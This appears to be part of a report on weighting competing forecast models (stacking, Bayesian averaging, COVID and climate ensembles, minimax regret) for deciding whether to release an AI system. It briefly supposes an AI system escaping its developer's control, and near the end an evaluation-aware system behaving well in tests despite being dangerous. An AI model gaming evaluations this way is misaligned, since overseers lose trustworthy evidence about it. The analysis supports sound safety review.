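Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, show how much a parameter's prior can affect a model's posterior probability. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and a model's prior for it is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the curve to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions, since both priors are almost flat in the relevant range, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. In the release example, such a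 change to model B would cut its weight from 10% to about 1% and switch the decision from delay to release, and few reviewers would notice the wider prior.

Bayesian averaging has a different problem when every candidate is wrong. In an example from Yao and his co-authors, the data come from a bell curve centred at 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates are bell curves of the same width, centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging gives all the weight to the candidate centred at 3, the closest to the truth. After 200 observations, the typical odds in its favour over the candidate centred at 4 are about 500 million to 1, although both are wrong and the second is almost as close. Such odds show only that one wrong model is closer to the truth than another under the conditions in which the data were collected.

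Stacking chooses the weights that make the combination predict well, without asking which candidate is true. It uses leave-one-out predictions and maximises

(1/n) · Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, model k)

where the weights wₖ are not negative and add up to 1. With plenty of data in the example, stacking puts about 60% of the weight on the curve centred at 3 and 40% on the one centred at 4. Compared with the true curve, the single candidate loses an average of 0.08 in log score on each new observation, and the mixture only about 0.01.

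The mixture is still wrong because, whatever the weights, it is wider than the true curve. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats the original paper's caution that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. If two growth curves both leave out a limit on computing power, no mixture of them will include it.

Yao and his co-authors also compared stacking, Bayesian averaging and picking a single model on regression problems. When each of 15 candidates used only one of the 15 relevant inputs, so that all were wrong, stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. Bayesian averaging beat picking a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the data grew and it converged on one candidate. When the candidates included the true model, stacking found it with enough data, while Bayesian averaging did badly because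 of its priors.

Stacking also handles near-duplicate models better than Bayesian averaging does. If an analyst adds a second copy of a model, Bayesian averaging with equal priors doubles that model's total weight relative to the others, while the stacked prediction stays the same. This matters in AI forecasting because one team can easily produce a dozen versions of the same trend.

However, stacking is unstable when there is little data. Yao and colleagues found that their leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, a trend fitted to 15 AI systems can have at most three parameters.

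A simpler method makes each weight proportional to e raised to the candidate's estimated ELPD. In the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, this would give the best growth shape about 400 times the weight of the worst, or 20 times if METR's older results are added, although those scores hardly tested the growth curves. Yao and his co-authors suggest allowing for uncertainty in the scores, which moves the weights away from 0 and 1, but the scores still do not measure what the forecaster wants to know.

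The theory behind stacking does not cover distribution shift. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for using cross-validation when the true model is not among the candidates, but cross-validation estimates error on new data from the same source. If models A and B make identical predictions for every sandbox test and differ only about what happens after release, every choice of weights gets the same stacking score, so stacking can't determine whether B should get 0%, 3.4% or 100% of the weight.

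### Should weights follow past performance?

Reviewers might instead give more weight to candidates with better predictive records. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of this because dozens of teams published forecasts every week and soon learned the outcomes. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined these forecasts for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The teams predicted each state's reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving both a central estimate and a range of uncertainty.

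The researchers compared untrained ensembles, which treat every forecaster equally, with trained ones. The trained ensembles used the ten forecasters with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave more weight to the better ones. They developed the methods on forecasts up to the end of April 2021, fixed them on 3 May, and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022.

| Forecasts | Trained ensemble compared with equally weighted median |
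|---|---|
| US cases and deaths, development period | Better |
| US deaths, test period | Better |
| US cases, test period | Worse |
| European cases and deaths, test period | Worse |

A comparison limited to the development period would have favoured training for both cases and deaths. The researchers think the results for US cases and deaths diverged because deaths follow cases by some weeks. Good forecasters of deaths could use recent cases to anticipate changes in trend, so their forecasts remained good. Cases have no equally useful early signal, so the forecasters with the best recent records were often just extending the current trend.

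In July 2021, the forecaster Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as the forecaster's performance collapsed. Much the same happened with another forecaster in the Omicron wave. When the researchers calculated the ideal weights for each week in hindsight, one week's weights were little help in predicting the next week's.

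In a retrospective analysis of US cases, capping each forecaster's weight at 20% or 30% greatly improved the trained ensemble, mostly near the peaks of waves. A 10% cap, which gives all ten forecasters equal weight, was too low. The Hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022. Missing forecasts probably made the trained ensemble perform worse in Europe, where about half the teams covered only a few countries and some countries had forecasts from only a few of the top ten forecasters.

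The Hub could update its weights every week, but that was still not enough for forecasting cases. An evaluator who sees a few leading AI systems a year has far less information, and for catastrophic harm there are no outcomes to score.

Ray and colleagues' most consistent finding was that a median is safer than a mean, because teams sometimes submitted wild forecasts after software errors or bad data. The median is less suitable for a release decision, because it removes a minority warning along with the errors. If two models give a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and a third gives 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 11%. With a break-even point of 2%, a developer would release based on the median but delay based on the mean.

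Climate scientists have argued for years about whether to weight their models by how well they reproduce the past. *AOGCM predictions* (Reifen and Toumi, 2008) tested the idea on 17 models used by the UN's climate panel. Reifen and Toumi selected the models that simulated 20th-century surface temperatures in one period with a lower error than the whole group, then tested them on the following period. On average, these models no longer did better than the group, whether for global temperatures or for those in Europe and Siberia. The full paper, *Climate projections* (Reifen and Toumi, 2009), found no evidence that any subset significantly improved on using all the models.

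Averaging the forecasts of all the models works well partly because of algebra. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the models' squared errors. Suppose the truth is 10 and two models predict 4 and 10. Their squared errors are 36 and 0, which average 18. The average forecast of 7 has a squared error of 9, which is lower than 18 but much higher than the better model's 0.

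Knutti (2017) describes two main arguments against weighting climate models. First, scientists can measure how well a model simulates today's rainfall, but they don't agree on how to turn that into a measure of how well it projects the future. Second, relying on one or a few models may give a biased or overconfident result. In an abstract of earlier work, Knutti and others add that scientists may use the same data to build, evaluate and weight the models, so a good fit may not be independent evidence.

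Equal weights also have faults. If every model predicts large changes in rainfall but in different places, the average shows small changes everywhere, which none of the models predicts. Models may also share code and assumptions. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* explains that agreement is a sign of robustness only if the models are sufficiently independent. Knutti and his co-authors proposed weights that depend on both a model's performance and its similarity to others. They argued that treating all models as equals makes no sense for some questions, such as those about Arctic sea ice.

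These findings are compatible if the value of a past record depends on its connection with the target. A model that starts with far too little sea ice can't give a sensible date for when the ice will disappear, and there is reason to expect forecasters who use recent cases to keep predicting deaths well. A good fit to past temperatures or past waves, without such a reason, was much less useful. Evaluators of AI should therefore give extra weight to a record only if they can explain why the same skill matters for the target, and cap that weight in case the explanation is wrong.

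Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2013), in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions*, propose a more modest use of past performance, which is to set a bound on a model's error even when the past problems may have been different. For example, if week-long tasks are harder to predict than day-long ones, a model's error on day-long tasks is a reasonable lower limit for its error on week-long ones. This discourages overconfidence in every model but does not show which is best.

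### Minimax regret and safety margins

When reviewers can't agree on how to weight the models, they can use a decision rule that doesn't require weights. Manski describes two. Under the maximin rule, they choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the minimax-regret rule, they calculate each action's regret under each model, which is how much worse its outcome would be than the best action's if that model were right. They then choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

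| Action | Expected cost if A is right | Expected cost if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.5 | 15 | 14 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both rules favour delay here, but they can differ. If model B gave a 2.5% chance instead of 30%, the loss from releasing could be 1.25, so maximin would still favour delay. Minimax regret would favour release, because the regret from releasing if B is right would be only 0.25, compared with 0.5 from delaying if A is right. The rules disagree because minimax regret includes the loss from a needless delay, while maximin compares only worst-case losses.

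Minimax regret isn't neutral between the models, because with two models and two actions it picks the same action as minimizing expected cost with a weight of 50% on each model. A reviewer with good reason to give model B a weight of only 1% would find this far too cautious.

With more models, equal weighting and minimax regret can lead to different decisions. If someone adds 28 copies of model A to the list, equal weighting gives B one-thirtieth of the weight, or 3.3%, and the decision switches to release. Minimax regret stays the same, because the copies add no new possibility. This is an advantage of minimax regret when an interested party can supply as many models as it likes.

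The answer also depends on what the reviewer treats as unknown. Manski treats each credible theory as a possible state of the world, which here means one state for each model. A reviewer could instead treat whether the system crosses the threshold as the unknown and ignore the models' probabilities. Releasing would then have a regret of 49 if the system crosses, and delaying would have a regret of 1 if it does not. Minimax regret would favour delay even if the chance of crossing were one in a billion under every model.

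In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio use minimax regret to balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, without assigning weights to the climate models.

Manski also shows that minimax regret can favour splitting a decision, such as giving some patients one treatment and the rest another. If the danger were proportional to the number of users, the rule would mean releasing the system to about 3.4% of customers. The largest regret would then be 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 for a full delay. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control could do its full damage from a small release, and so could a single attacker with access to it. In those cases a limited release carries most of the risk of a full one, so splitting makes little sense.

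A safety margin is simpler. The reviewer multiplies the preferred model's estimate by a fixed factor and compares the result with the break-even point. Model A's estimate is 1% and the break-even point is 2%, so any factor above 2 leads to delay. Reviewers don't have to describe model B or agree on its weight, and they can set the factor before they see the results. METR's use of a 97.5% upper limit in its projection for OpenAI served a similar purpose.

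A multiplied margin shrinks along with the estimate, while doubts about the model may not. Giving B a weight of 10% raises the estimated chance from 1% to 3.9%, the same as multiplying it by a margin of 3.9. Now suppose model A's estimate for the next system is 0.1% and B's is still 30%. The margin raises A's estimate to only 0.39%, so the reviewer releases the system. With 10% weight on B, the estimated chance is still about 3.1%, so the reviewer delays. A fixed factor is reasonable for errors that scale with the estimate, such as a small mistake in task lengths, but it gives little protection if the preferred model is wrong about how the danger arises.

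Expected cost seems the best starting point because it uses everything the reviewer knows and shows which weight the decision depends on. Minimax regret is a useful check when the weights have little basis. Manski concedes that when neither action is best under every credible theory, a planner can call a choice reasonable but cannot call it optimal. A planner who accepted a single theory could claim to have made the best choice, but that claim would be only as reliable as the theory.

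### Can the most alarming model always decide?

The main objection to keeping several models is that the most alarming one can always determine the decision. Under maximin, someone who wants to block a release needs only to add a model that predicts disaster. Minimax regret has nearly the same weakness. Even under expected cost, a model in which a crossing is certain would reverse the decision in the example with a weight of just over 1%. According to this objection, no developer could ever release anything, because somebody can always imagine a worse model.

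One reply is to set standards for admitting models. Manski says the list of possible theories is subjective but should not be arbitrary, and should come from combining plausible theory with available data. For AI evaluation, reviewers could require a candidate model to fit existing results about as well as its rivals, describe how the harm would occur, and make at least one prediction that a test could prove wrong. The same standards should apply to reassuring models, including Model A, which needs a reason to think its 1% holds outside the sandbox.

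The standards must not exclude a model just because its conclusion is extreme. Ray and his co-authors considered removing outlying forecasts before combining the rest, but warned that occasionally only one or two models had correctly predicted exponential growth. A filter that compared forecasts with each other could have removed the only early warning of the Delta wave. Reviewers should therefore judge how the analyst built the model and how well it explains the evidence, and ignore how far its conclusion is from those of other models.

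Limiting the cost assigned to a crossing also helps. If a reviewer treats that cost as infinite, any model with a weight above zero can block every release. If the cost is fixed at 50 times that of a delay, a model with a weight below 1% can't reverse the decision, even if it predicts disaster with certainty. Without a limit, a developer can't compare two actions that both carry some risk, and delay usually carries some too. This is a reason to set a limit even for human extinction, though some people will object that its cost has no sensible upper bound.

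Weights should also be open to challenge. If the reviewer publishes them with the switching point, critics can argue about whether model B's weight should be above 3.4%, which is a much narrower question than whether the system is safe. A developer may present evidence that B has failed elsewhere, and an outside expert may argue that A has never been tested on comparable systems. A reviewer who chooses a single model hides this disagreement by setting the other weights to zero without having to defend them.

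The last reply is to count the full cost of needless delay. The example assumed that the delay removes the danger. If it removes only half, then with 10% weight on B, delaying costs 1 for the delay plus 0.975 for the remaining risk. That total of 1.975 is slightly more than the 1.95 for releasing now. Delays can also repeat, and if the same untested model justifies a second delay at the next review, the two together cost 2, also more than releasing at the start. A reviewer who invokes an alarming model should therefore say what the delay will accomplish and what evidence would end it.

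These replies fail for maximin, because the most pessimistic model that meets the admission standards does determine the decision. They work better for expected cost, where an alarming model influences the decision only in proportion to its weight. That weight will often be a matter of judgment, and an admission standard can be too strict or too loose, but a reviewer who relies on the single best-scoring model makes the same judgment less visibly.

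### The value of waiting for a test

The reviewer usually has choices besides release and permanent delay. One may be to wait for a test, designed as the previous section described, for which models A and B predict different results. If the test were certain to show which model is right, the reviewer would release if it is A, at an expected cost of 0.5, and delay if it is B, at a cost of 1. The value of the test is the expected cost of the best choice without it minus the average of these two costs, weighted by the probabilities of A and B.

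| Weight on B | Cost of the best choice without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.65 (release) | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 3.4% | 1.00 (either) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 1.00 (delay) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1.00 (delay) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 (delay) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The test is most valuable when the choice between releasing and delaying is close. If the full delay would last ten weeks and the loss from it builds up evenly, a reviewer who gives B a 10% weight should be willing to wait up to four and a half weeks for the result. A reviewer who gives B a 1% weight, and would release without the test, should still wait about ten days.

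Real tests make mistakes, and these can quickly reduce a test's value. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if B is right and 10% of the time if A is right. A result without a warning lowers the weight on B from 10% to about 2.4%, which is below the switching point, so the reviewer can release. The test is worth 0.125, or about nine days of the ten-week delay. If the test gave a warning only 60% of the time when B is right, no warning would leave the weight on B at 4.7%, which is above the switching point. The reviewer would delay whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

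A test of a system that can recognise evaluations may well fall into that second group, because the system could behave well in the test even if model B is right. Before paying for a test, the reviewer should therefore check whether a reassuring result would be strong enough to change the decision.
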